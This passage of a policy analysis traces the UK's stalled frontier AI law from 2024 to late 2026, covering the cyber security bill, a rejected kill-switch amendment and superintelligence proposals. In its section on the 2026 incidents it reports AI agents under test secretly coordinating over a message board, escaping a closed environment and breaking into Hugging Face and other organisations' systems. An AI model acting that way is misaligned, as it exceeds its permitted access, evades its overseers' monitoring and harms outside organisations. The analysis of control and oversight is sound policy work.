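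The manifesto, published the next day, promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The sentence, which Computer Weekly quoted in full, gave no date and did not mention testing or the institute.

In the King's Speech on 17 July, the new government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful AI models. The UK government's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024) gives the names of 29 planned laws in square brackets, including one for a football regulator, but gives no name beside the sentence on AI. GZERO Media's *From Sunak to Starmer* reported that the government had pulled an AI bill from the speech at the last minute, for undisclosed reasons. Lawyers found nothing about the law's likely contents in the speech or its briefing notes, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation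 in the King’s speech*. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute (2024), welcomed the commitment but urged ministers to keep up momentum and bring forward a bill as soon as they could.

### What the short bill would have done

Kyle gave the first official outline nine days later, in the written statement in which he commissioned Clifford's plan for the AI industry. In the text published by DSIT, he promised "highly targeted" proposals that would apply to a few developers and create no new rules for people who only use AI. The proposals would concern "the AI systems of tomorrow and not today". He argued that the law would help growth by ending uncertainty for developers, and promised to consult on it "shortly". At the end of the month, he and the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, discussed a possible bill with Google, Microsoft and Apple, according to a Financial Times report cited in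 Iptegrity's *Whatever happened to the AI Bill?*.

Kyle told a Financial Times conference in November that the voluntary agreement on testing was "working, it's a good code", and that the bill would make such agreements legally binding on the leading developers. The bill would also turn the institute into an arm's-length body with "the independence to act fully in the interests of British citizens", according to Slashdot's *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle*. Computing reported that he had assured technology companies it would not become a "Christmas tree bill", to which everybody adds a favourite measure. The Guardian's *UK ministers delay AI regulation amid plans for more ‘comprehensive’ bill* (2025) later reported that, under the bill's main duty, companies would have had to hand over their models for the institute to test.

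| Subject | Arrangement in late 2024 | Short bill, as Kyle and the press described it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models for testing | Each developer decides | A legal duty to hand them over |
| Safety promises made at Bletchley and Seoul | No penalty for breaking them | Binding on the leading developers |
| Companies that made no promises | Free to stay outside | Bound by the same standards if they build the most powerful models |
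| The institute | Part of DSIT; ministers can close it without legislation | An arm's-length body with a permanent remit in law |

The first two rows are hard to reconcile. *UK's AI safety code won't be stricter when made law* (Hersey, 2024) reported Kyle telling MPs in December that the law would not impose stricter safety-testing conditions on developers than the voluntary framework did. But a law that copied the Bletchley and Seoul texts verbatim might have contained no duty to hand over an unreleased model. If Kyle's "code" included the institute's unpublished arrangements with individual developers, the duty could have been substantial. Ministers published no draft that would settle the question.

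Even a bill that required nothing new of Anthropic or OpenAI would have changed their position. A company that stopped cooperating would have been breaking the law, and a new competitor could not have gained time by refusing tests that the others accepted. The second effect is probably why Kyle kept mentioning new entrants. It would also have addressed one of the Conservatives' own worries about voluntary arrangements.

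A statutory footing would also have meant that ministers needed Parliament's consent to abolish the institute or rewrite its remit, though they could still have cut its budget. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an earlier government AI body in the same department, was meant to become independent but never did. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) argues that this made the centre less effective. Independence alone, however, would not have given the AI testers access to any models.

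Parliament had little evidence to judge whether the voluntary code was working as well as Kyle claimed. In May 2024 the Commons science committee had asked the government which models the institute had been unable to get, if any, and why. According to Whittaker in *Governance of AI*, ministers answered in January 2025 that many details of the institute's work with developers were commercially sensitive.

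### Choices in the drafting

The Tony Blair Institute published its paper in September 2024, while officials were drafting the bill. The institute called it a joint position of industry, academia and civil society. Contributors included Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and policy directors from Microsoft and Meta, though they did not necessarily agree with every point. Their involvement makes the paper a fair guide to the law the companies might have tolerated, but is also a reason to read its advice on enforcement with some care.

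Ministers first had to decide how much the bill should cover. A narrow bill could have passed quickly and with little opposition, since it would bind perhaps a dozen companies, many of which had already agreed to something similar. But it would have left out most of the harms that people meet in daily life, such as biased loan decisions. The Tony Blair Institute accepted a narrow bill on condition that existing regulators received more money and there was a timetable for dealing with other risks. It suggested calling the measure a "frontier-AI safety bill" so that nobody would mistake it for a general law on AI.

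Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, wanted the general law. He introduced a private member's bill in 2023 and again in March 2025. Such bills come from members of Parliament who are not ministers, and seldom pass without government support. His would create an AI Authority to make sure that regulators take account of AI and approach it consistently (AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Act 2024* (2024)). Supporters of this approach argue that AI crosses the boundaries between regulators and that some sectors have no regulator. The Tony Blair Institute gave educational technology as an example. But a body that coordinates regulators could not compel anyone to hand over an unreleased model unless Parliament also gave it that power.

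The bill also needed a way to identify the most powerful models. Computing power is the simplest measure, because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 calculations, and President Biden's executive order of 2023 used one ten times higher, 10^26. California's proposed law, SB 1047, added a second threshold, a training cost of $100 million, which spared academics and start-ups. All these figures go out of date as developers learn to build more capable models with less computing.

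A capability threshold is based directly on the danger, such as a model's ability to carry out a cyber-attack without help. But a model has to be tested to find out whether it has crossed the threshold, so the threshold cannot easily determine which models must be tested. This problem was acute for Labour's promise of November 2023, which would have required companies to report *before* training a model above a certain capability, when nobody could yet measure what the model would do. In practice officials would have had to predict capability from computing power. The Tony Blair Institute recommended combining several measures and keeping the numbers out of the Act, so that officials and experts could revise them. This is sensible for a fast-moving technology, but it would also allow a minister who disliked the law to raise the threshold until the law covered almost nobody.

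Under a testing duty, a company must submit its model for testing but can release it whatever the results. A licensing law, of the kind ControlAI proposed, would make the company wait for permission. Licensing is the better choice if one thinks some models should not be released at all, but it requires the state to define what counts as safe enough. The Tony Blair Institute argued in 2024 that nobody had established standards for that. It also doubted that Britain could do much by blocking a release at home while the rest of the world used the model.

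The paper listed penalties between those two options, including fines, delayed releases, and exclusion from government contracts or from public resources such as UK Biobank, a large collection of health data. It said that fines do little to change companies' behaviour, but still called for enforcement powers in the bill to show developers that compliance mattered.

One of its suggestions looks worse after the events of 2026. To spare companies duplicate tests, it proposed that Britain need not repeat those already done in another country that had signed the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, as the United States had. Under such a law, an American company might have met its British duty by passing American tests, and the White House could have asked for priority in September 2026 without putting anyone in breach of British law.

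The Tony Blair Institute was firmest about the AI Safety Institute's role. It wanted an independent technical body, free of day-to-day political control, that would develop tests, help outside assessors and tell the public which companies were complying. That body would leave penalties to existing regulators where possible, to the technology secretary in the meantime, and perhaps to a new regulator later. Like defenders of voluntary access, the Tony Blair Institute wanted companies to keep trusting the testers, and its paper cited respected bodies without regulatory powers, such as Britain's National Physical Laboratory and its American equivalent.

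The objection is that the institute's staff would understand a danger but lack the power to stop it. If they found an alarming ability in a model a week before its launch, they would have to persuade a minister to act, who might also be seeking investment from the company. The paper addressed part of this problem by recommending safeguards against politicising enforcement, but did not specify them. A regulator could act faster, though its staff might learn less. Labour chose an advisory role for the institute and never said publicly who would enforce the duties that the bill was to create.

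### How the dates slipped

Officials had expected to have a draft ready by the end of 2024. In November Kyle spoke of legislation in the following year, but press accounts of his speech differed on the deadline. Tech Monitor reported that he would present the bill in the current parliamentary session, which ended in spring 2026. The Financial Times text reproduced by Slashdot said "the current parliament", which can last until 2029, so under that wording Labour still has time to keep its promise.

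On 10 January 2025 ministers renewed the commitment, telling the Commons science committee that they would legislate and would consult shortly (SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025)). DSIT repeated the commitment on 13 January in its response to Clifford and gave a date for the consultation. By March, lawyers did not expect the bill before the summer, "if at all", according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US* (2025).

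The plan for a short bill ended in June 2025, when the Guardian reported that Kyle now intended to introduce a "comprehensive" bill, covering copyright as well as safety, in the session after the next King's Speech. Less than a year earlier, he had told the companies that he would not write that kind of bill.

Kendall replaced Kyle that September. Her department neither withdrew the promise nor set a new date for it. In mid-2024 the government had presented the law as certain and said a consultation would come shortly. On 26 January 2026 one of Kendall's ministers, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, told the Lords that the government did not speculate about legislation in future sessions. She said she would keep peers informed "should and when" it brought forward a consultation ahead of any potential legislation (Westminster Brief).

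Holmes wrote in Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*, published around March 2026, that ministers had also indicated the previous autumn that a consultation was coming. He expected no AI bill in the next King's Speech, and the speech in May did not include one.

| When | What Labour promised or the press expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Binding rules "urgently" after an election victory | No bill in the 29 months after the election |
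| July 2024 | A consultation "shortly" | None by March 2026 |
| Second half of 2024 | A draft bill by the end of the year | None appeared |
| November 2024 | Legislation in 2025 | No bill in 2025 |
| January 2025 | The consultation in spring 2025 | None that spring |
| March 2025 | Press expectation of a bill in the summer, if at all | In June ministers planned a larger bill instead |
| June 2025 | A comprehensive bill in the next session | No AI bill in the King's Speech of May 2026 |
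| Autumn 2025 | A consultation, according to Holmes | None by March 2026 |

### Why the bill kept slipping

The Guardian gave the most direct explanation, reporting that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the Trump administration because they feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. The timing supports this. Kyle was still promising a law in December 2024 and January 2025, before Trump took office, and the delay became public within weeks of the inauguration. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day, ending the American reporting duty that Kyle had cited to Donelan as an example. A British law that would once have followed American policy would now have departed from it. The Tony Blair Institute had warned in September 2024 that the US election could affect how American companies and politicians received the bill.

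Trump's return to office cannot explain the first missed deadlines, however, because Biden was still president when ministers did not name the bill in the King's Speech and when the promised consultation failed to appear that autumn. Ordinary caution about a difficult subject is enough to explain those delays. The Tony Blair Institute itself advised the government not to rush, and thought early 2025 would be the ideal time to introduce the bill.

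Fear of deterring investment better explains the whole period. Kyle and Reeves consulted large technology companies within a month of taking office, and nearly all of Kyle's public statements about the bill were meant to reassure them. But the fear was as strong in July 2024, when ministers promised the law, as in 2025, when they postponed it. Ministers had also argued that the bill would help investors by ending uncertainty, and eighteen months of announcements without a text prolonged it. The worry about investment probably made the bill easy to give up, and Trump's return then gave ministers a reason to do so.

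The copyright dispute came later. The government had proposed letting AI companies train models on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out, which enraged musicians, writers and film-makers. Their supporters in the Lords tried to use the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which covered other uses of data, to make companies disclose what they had trained on. Ministers replied that this was the wrong bill, and Kyle told the Commons in May 2025 that a separate one should deal with copyright. Hockley (2025), in *UK delays AI bill at pivotal moment*, linked the new delay to Kyle's struggle to get the data bill through.

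The copyright dispute explains why a short bill became a long one, and so why ministers expected at least another year of delay. It does not explain the earlier delay, because the short bill was already in trouble by March. It also explains little of the delay after June 2025, when the data bill became an Act. A government source had told The Guardian that work on copyright would "begin in earnest" at that point, yet eleven months later the King's Speech still had no AI bill. The government also chose to combine the two subjects, attaching a measure that several developers had partly accepted to one that bitterly divided them from the creative industries.

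Lack of parliamentary time is the weakest of the explanations. The government had a crowded programme, with the 29 named measures, and the dispute over the data bill took up hours in the Lords. But the session that began in July 2024 ran for almost two years, when most last about one, and a narrow bill on a few companies could have been short. Above all, ministers could have published a consultation without using any parliamentary time, and they did not. The obstacle must therefore have come earlier, when ministers had to decide what they wanted.

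### "Existing expert regulators"

By 2026 ministers were defending the absence of a law on principle. On 26 January the Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked what plans the government had to regulate superintelligent AI, meaning systems that far surpass human abilities (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). Baroness Lloyd answered that people still disagreed about what superintelligence was and whether anyone could build it. Like Feryal Clark the previous July, she said that regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use, and that they were already acting. The Information Commissioner's Office had issued guidance on AI and data protection, and the medicines regulator was setting up supervised trials of AI as a medical device. The AI Security Institute would supply regulators with information, and the Action Plan would help them build expertise.

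Regulating the use of AI through existing regulators has considerable advantages. A medicines regulator already understands the harm a wrong diagnosis can do, whereas a general AI regulator would have to learn it. Rules on use also cover harm from models of every size, including those too small to fall under a frontier law. Regulators can apply these rules to any company operating in Britain, wherever the underlying model was trained.

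Lloyd's examples were both about use, although Hunt had asked about development. Hunt cited a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about autonomous systems that might evade human control. He also quoted the institute on the possibility of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. A Liberal Democrat peer then asked how the government could claim to take superintelligence seriously when it could not "get round even to publishing a consultation".

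Ministers had themselves drawn the distinction that Hunt relied on. In their January 2025 reply to the science committee, which Whittaker quotes, they wrote that existing regulators were in most cases best placed to apply rules to the *use* of AI. They presented this as necessary in addition to requirements on developers of the most powerful models. The regulators were therefore meant to work alongside the law, but by January 2026 ministers were citing them when peers asked what had happened to it.

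The subject came up again twice within nine days. On 29 January Hunt opened a debate on an international moratorium on developing superintelligence, and thanked ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament (2026)). Lloyd replied that AI must remain "secure and controllable", and that Britain would be safest as a global leader in developing and using it, the Church Times reported. Clifford had made the same argument about influence.

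On 3 February another minister, Lord Leong, accepted that some experts expected AI to exceed human abilities by 2030, with significant effects on the economy and national security (Parallel Parliament (2026)). A questioner said that leading companies had repeatedly broken their safety pledges, and asked when regulation would come. The government replied that it would "legislate where necessary", carefully and without stifling innovation (Westminster Brief, *AI Superintelligence*). It did not say what event or finding would make a law necessary, whereas Sunak's government had at least published a list of conditions.

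Holmes made a different argument against the defence in Computer Weekly. He called the choice between innovation and regulation a false one, and cited Britain's supervised trials for financial technology, which nearly a hundred jurisdictions had copied. He also cited regulators that ministers relied on. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, the Information Commissioner's Office and Ofcom, the communications regulator, had just told a parliamentary committee that AI was changing faster than traditional regulation could. The equality commission's budget had been frozen for over a decade. Holmes added that the government itself said it needed new Acts to deal with frontier AI, copyright, chatbots and the planned AI Growth Lab.

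Holmes's evidence weakens the claim that existing regulators can cope with AI in general. It is less relevant to unreleased frontier models, which his AI Authority would not have seen either. The critics therefore agreed that ministers should legislate but wanted different laws. A short bill would have disappointed Holmes, and his own bill would not have provided much of the control over superintelligence that Hunt wanted. This disagreement made it easier for the government to continue without legislating.

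### What the public wanted

Surveys gave ministers no reason to think a law would be unpopular. In March 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, published a survey in which 88% of people thought the government should be able to stop the use of AI products that posed a serious risk. More than 75% wanted the government or regulators to oversee AI safety, rather than private companies alone. The Guardian reported these results without the sample size or the exact questions. Holmes cited a later Ada Lovelace Institute finding, also without the sample size, that 89% supported an independent AI regulator. His bill would create one, so he has an interest in the figure.

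Majorities of this size are common when a question mentions a serious risk and no drawbacks. As reported, neither survey included a question on whether people would still want a law if it delayed a useful product or sent a company's investment abroad, the drawbacks that worried ministers. The 88% figure also concerns stopping a product in use, a much stronger power than anything in Kyle's short bill. The bill would have let the institute test a model and warn ministers about it, but neither Kyle nor the press described any power to stop its release.

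## Responding to the AI incidents of 2026 without a frontier AI law

In July 2026 AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking abilities in what should have been a closed environment. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to communicate through a message board. They exchanged 70,000 messages and files over several days without anyone noticing, and about 700 of them carried out the attack. The attack reached the platform's production database, which its live service uses. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

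OpenAI later found that its models had also used "publicly exposed credentials" on other services, according to Mondaq (2026). Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had compromised the systems of three organisations. It blamed a misunderstanding with the partner running the tests, which had left the models connected to the internet. Meta reported a similar incident, and the AI Security Institute had one in the last week of July.

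All of these agents were being tested, so a law that applied only when a company released a product would not have covered them. Even the short bill that Kyle described in 2024 might have missed the attack on Hugging Face. It would mainly have required developers to hand models over for testing, and these models caused the harm during the developer's own tests.

In her letter of 4 September, Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked Narayan what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces the UK's data protection law, said it was "monitoring developments closely" and already had regular contact with OpenAI and Anthropic.

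### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

On 27 November the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions, announced some of its online services were disrupted. It later confirmed a cyber-attack. Payments continued, and the department said it had no evidence that customers' data had been lost, although investigators were still checking whether anyone had viewed or removed information.

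Three days later Burnham told the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons select committees, that AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack. According to 10 Downing Street, he based this on the attack's speed and nature, and acknowledged that investigations were continuing. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) noted that the government had not identified the tools or methods, and said the government's assessment should not be mistaken for a completed forensic finding.

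Burnham may well be right. The National Cyber Security Centre had reported a marked rise since September in AI-assisted attacks, in which a model plans the steps, operates ordinary hacking tools and adapts when something fails. But the centre said these attacks exploited old weaknesses and gave attackers no abilities that ordinary criminals lacked. AI had made such attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Speed is therefore a reason to suspect AI, but not proof, because people have long used fast automated tools.

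Burnham mentioned the attack on the DWP while arguing that humans must always keep control of AI systems, but it is an odd example of losing control. If AI was involved, the most likely explanation is that people used it as they intended, whereas at Hugging Face the developer had lost control of its agents. A law on frontier developers might make a model harder to misuse, but it would do little if the attackers had downloaded an open model. The best way to protect the DWP was probably to fix its weaknesses before anyone exploited them.

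Burnham's immediate orders were mostly about such defences. He called for an urgent investigation, an expert-led review at the DWP and a rapid review of every department's cyber security. These steps needed no new legislation and would be useful even if investigators found no trace of AI.

### Narayan's three positions on legislation

Burnham had already given AI more weight in government by letting Narayan attend Cabinet. He told the Commons on 9 September that this had "lifted the level of the conversation about artificial intelligence". Narayan could now argue with senior colleagues in person, but had no new authority over any company.

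Narayan's public position on a law varied by audience. In early August he told Reuters that the government would consider compulsory testing before deployment if that became the best way to keep the public safe. He did not want to obsess over the mechanism, according to ITPro's *Reports*. He also called Britain's early access to models a rare advantage, a month before Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1.

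At the Labour conference in the autumn, he argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it "currently illegal to develop a frontier large language model" of the usual kind there. He added that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), John Buyers of the law firm CMS said Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". Developers may train a model on material they own or have licensed. If they use other people's work without permission, the owners can sue, but the developers are unlikely to have committed a crime. In the same article, Gregor Schmid of Taylor Wessing cited the closest British case, in which the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the maker of an image generator.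 Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in Britain.

The Getty case shows that copyright would do little against the dangers under discussion, because a company can train its model in the United States and sell it in Britain. A rich developer can also buy licences, and copyright law does not regulate whether the resulting model is safe. Narayan's point about infrastructure was true at the time, but the government was spending billions of pounds and designating AI Growth Zones to change that. A de facto ban caused by a shortage of electricity will weaken as that policy succeeds.

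On 12 October, Narayan sounded more willing to legislate. In a speech at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, he promised to "legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan, 2026). He compared the AI Security Institute with the factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Earlier laws protecting child workers had achieved little, he said, because the state could not enforce them. The comparison is a good argument for expertise, but it can also be used against him, because the institute, unlike the factory inspectors, has no laws to enforce.

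In his written statement that day, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) reported that two pilot programmes had used AI to find and fix 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 participating departments, and he extended the work urgently. Officials were also planning how the government should respond when AI agents cause serious harm, and would explore whether British hardware could help outsiders verify developers' claims about their systems. On the law, he said only that ministers were considering how to strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, for instance through reports of near misses.

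Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute found no new regulatory power, no timetable and "no obligation on AI developers" in the announcement. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, she added that even incident reporting might apply only to victims. Her criticism was fair about the law, but less so about the repairs to government software, which had already happened.

On 30 November Burnham announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which he would chair, to pursue the technology's opportunities and manage its risks. He had divided responsibility for AI between the business department and the Cabinet Office, and a committee led by the prime minister could settle their disagreements. The committee has no more power over OpenAI than Narayan had in August, and whether it makes the government stricter will depend on what Burnham decides when investment and safety conflict.

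### How the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill works

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was the only government bill in Parliament that ministers proposed to use against the risks of AI agents. They had announced it in July 2024 for another purpose, to update the Network and Information Systems Regulations of 2018. The regulations require operators of essential services, such as energy, transport, health and drinking water, to protect their computer systems and report serious incidents. They also cover online marketplaces, search engines and cloud companies.

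Hunton's *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters UK Parliament* (2025) lists the organisations that the bill would add:

- medium and large data centres;
- medium and large companies that manage other organisations' IT;
- companies that control large electrical loads for smart appliances;
- "critical suppliers", which a regulator designates because an essential service depends on them.

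The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would give an organisation 24 hours from becoming aware of a significant incident to notify its regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre. A full report would be due within 72 hours. Under the 2018 rules, operators report incidents that have actually done harm, but the bill would also cover incidents "capable of" doing harm, according to Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill Progresses Through Parliament*. Data centres, IT managers and digital services would then have to identify and inform the customers they thought had been harmed, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

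The penalties for serious breaches would depend on a company's turnover. Ministers could also direct regulators and the organisations they supervise to act against a threat to national security, for example by monitoring their systems more closely or isolating part of a network.

The duties mostly fall on possible victims of an attack, and this was deliberate. Westminster Brief reported that a minister described the existing rules to Parliament as "a targeted security intervention" and said the government regulated only where it must. The bill excludes government services, so it would not have applied to the DWP. After that attack, ministers promised an amendment committing them to review whether the bill should cover such services. Departments would have no new duty during the review.

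### The attempt to add AI developers

Campaigners had raised AI long before the government did. PauseAI UK (2026), which wants a halt to frontier AI development, sent MPs evidence on the bill in January. In the Lords, Lionel Tarassenko proposed three amendments on statutory powers for the AI Security Institute. The government rejected Lord Birt's idea of a single cyber regulator that could recommend bringing new sectors under the rules. Ministers proposed 64 amendments of their own, some on high-risk technology suppliers.

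The government's main AI amendment came on 19 October, a week after Narayan's speech. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described the amendment's aim as improving the government's understanding of how AI cyber incidents happen and preventing repeats. Ministers would consult industry and write the detailed rules later in secondary legislation, which Parliament approves with much less debate than an Act.

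Smith (2026) described the clause more dramatically in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. She wrote that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refused. She argued that the foreign developer of an AI model used by an energy company could come under the rules as a critical supplier. Smith opposed the clause and complained that Parliament would have about one day to examine it. She cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union.

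Both accounts could be accurate, because a broad clause can give ministers wide powers that they intend to use only for studying incidents. Smith's complaint about scrutiny is therefore strong, since the important choices would come in rules that nobody had yet seen. Her evidence on delays is weaker. It suggests that stricter regulation may mean Europeans miss some early releases, but the difference is four percentage points, and the percentages do not distinguish a trivial model from an important one.

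If Smith read the clause correctly, ministers had put a small version of the promised frontier AI bill into a law about cyber security. The clause would cover fewer risks than the promised bill, since a model that helped someone design a pathogen would not necessarily threaten a computer network. It could still give the state its first legal way to test a model without the developer's agreement.

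### The rejected shutdown power

Ministers refused another addition outright. In May 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed letting the technology secretary switch off a data centre or an AI system that posed a catastrophic risk to life, essential services or national security. ControlAI and 11 MPs, including the former Conservative science minister George Freeman, supported the amendment. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that data-centre operators would have had to install the necessary equipment and practise using it. They would have received as much notice as possible and could have challenged an order in the High Court. After a shutdown, they would have had to reduce the risk and monitor for incidents before restarting.

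Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar power in the Lords in September. On 4 September, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were themselves exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security. A week later the government rejected his amendment. A spokesperson said in LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026) that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking access to models at home would not stop people building or misusing them elsewhere. Officials said they were still considering narrower measures.

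The government's argument is correct about a model running in another country, but Sobel's supporters were concerned about systems in Britain. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, wanted the power for attacks launched from British data centres and for superintelligence developed in Britain. A British minister could physically stop the machines involved, and the growth policy is bringing more of them to the country. Ministers might achieve something similar with their power to direct organisations during a national security threat, but Clement-Jones said the government lacked a clear power to order an emergency shutdown.

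A shutdown could also do great harm, because the same building may host a hospital's records. Sobel's notice period and right of appeal were meant to guard against mistakes, though the notice also gives fast-moving agents more time. In *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, Kelly (2026) reported another objection, that British companies would still depend on foreign technology. A switch that cut off an American model could leave them without a replacement.

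By early December the bill was nearly finished but was not yet law. Its main stages, most of them listed on UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), were these:

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| 12 November 2025 | Introduced in the Commons |
| 16 June 2026 | Passed by the Commons |
| 14 July 2026 | Second reading in the Lords, the debate on its principles |
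| 1 and 3 September 2026 | Lords committee sittings |
| 24 November 2026 | Commons considered the Lords' amendments |
| 7 December 2026 | Lords due to consider the Commons' changes |

### What the bill would require after an attack like July's

Suppose the OpenAI agents had broken into a British water company's production database instead of Hugging Face, on the same dates. The company notices on 13 July, and the water supply is not interrupted. The table compares each party's obligations under the 2018 rules with those it would have if the bill were already in force.

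| Party | 2018 rules | With the bill in force |
|---|---|---|
| The water company | Probably no report, because the supply continued | Notice to its regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre by 14 July; full report by 16 July |
| An IT company that manages its systems, if the agents got in there too | Generally outside the rules | The same two reports, then a warning to affected customers |
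| OpenAI, as developer of the agents | Nothing | Nothing, unless a regulator had designated it a critical supplier or new rules under the October clause applied |

The bill would be an improvement for the water company and the government. Officials would hear of the break-in within a day, even if the water supply had not been interrupted, and could warn other companies. If the threat to national security was serious enough, ministers could tell the company to isolate its networks. Data protection law might also require a report to the Information Commissioner if the database contained personal details.

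But the company could only describe what it saw, a fast and unusually persistent intruder. Its full report would be due four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI would hold the best evidence, including the 70,000 messages, and the bill's basic reporting rules would not oblige it to send that evidence to the British authorities, though it might well cooperate voluntarily.

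Designating OpenAI as a critical supplier might not solve the problem. A regulator would have to do so before an attack, and the status is meant for companies on which an essential service depends. Even if OpenAI supplied the water company's customer-service assistant, the attack would have come from an unrelated test. The criminal law on hacking would also be awkward to apply, because it depends on what a person intended, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to leave the test.

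A duty to report near misses would help only if it applied to developers. If the water company had to report them, the result would be a record of failed break-ins. A duty on OpenAI could have alerted officials when the agents first contacted one another, but OpenAI did not notice the contact for days. A useful rule would therefore also have to make developers monitor their tests and contain them properly.

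Like a duty to submit models, such a rule would be hard to enforce against a company that ran its tests in the United States. Ministers were right that some of the problem was outside their control, but they could still have required companies that sell in Britain to report attacks on British victims when they learn of them.

### Three proposals for a stronger law

In September 2026 Sobel introduced a separate bill, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted. It would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying or operating artificial superintelligence. The bill defines this as an AI system that can seriously damage Britain's security through its "capability to neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". It would also let the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources that could contribute to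 such a system, and would commit Britain to seeking an international ban.

The definition usefully describes the danger without naming a technology that may soon be obsolete, but nobody can be sure a system meets it until the system exists, and by then a ban may be hard to enforce. The power over precursors would matter more in practice. Ministers would have to decide which chips, data centres or training runs to restrict, and depending on how cautious they were, they could stop a good deal of ordinary research or none at all.

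The bill was listed for its second reading on 13 November. It had no government support and, according to Mondaq, was unlikely to go much further. It is unclear whether MPs debated it that day. A single objection is usually enough to block a private member's bill that runs out of time on a Friday, so a lack of progress would be little guide to how many MPs agreed with it. The closest the government came to a reply was Narayan's claim at the Labour conference that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, a claim the lawyers rejected.

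In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses, called for an AI bill to address the "scale and seriousness of threats posed to human rights". Its press notice of 14 September also called for a single regulator. The committee's proposal is closer to Lord Holmes's than to Sobel's, since it would cover harm from AI in general, while Sobel's bill concerns a kind of system that nobody has yet built. Ministers had already answered such proposals by pointing to existing regulators, which mostly deal with AI in use and would not supervise a developer's tests.

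The most complete proposal came from the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee in *Guardrails for Growth*. According to SCL, the committee wanted an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and argued that safeguards would help the economy by giving businesses more confidence to adopt AI. The government had made the same argument about trust but had not introduced such a law. The committee estimated that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years.

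Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but each company defined "unsafe" for itself and judged its own systems. Former employees described commercial pressure, as well as contracts and financial incentives that discouraged staff from raising concerns. The committee identified ten gaps. The right-hand column shows the nearest measure the government had taken or proposed by early December.

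| Gap identified by the committee | Nearest government measure |
|---|---|
| No definition of unacceptable harm or risk | Companies set their own thresholds under the Seoul commitments |
| No legal power to obtain models | Voluntary access; possibly the October clause |
| No independent verification of developers' safety claims | A promise to explore verification through hardware |
| Too little control over training, testing, internal use and containment | Narayan's appeal to companies to investigate unexpected behaviour |
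| No compulsory safety assessment before high-risk systems are deployed | Voluntary testing by the institute |
| No compulsory reporting of incidents and near misses | Reports by essential services under the cyber bill; near misses under consideration |
| No power to halt unsafe development or deployment | Shutdown amendment rejected |
| Too few safeguards for models that cannot be recalled | Institute tests of open models after release |
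| Inadequate liability and compensation | No specific measure in the October statement |
| Too little protection for whistleblowers | Narayan's appeal to companies to listen to their scientists |

The committee wanted to divide the work of filling these gaps rather than leave it all to the AI Security Institute. Ministers would decide what risks the country should accept, the institute would supply the technical evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the rules. The regulator would be able to demand independent checks, pause risky training or testing, block a release and suspend a service. The Tony Blair Institute had suggested a similar division of work in 2024.

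Of the three proposals, only this one dealt directly with what happened in July. The committee wanted its safeguards to apply during development, and it listed containment and incident reporting among the gaps. The proposal would face the same difficulty with American test sites as any other British law, but a regulator able to suspend a service in Britain would have bargaining power that neither Narayan nor the institute had.

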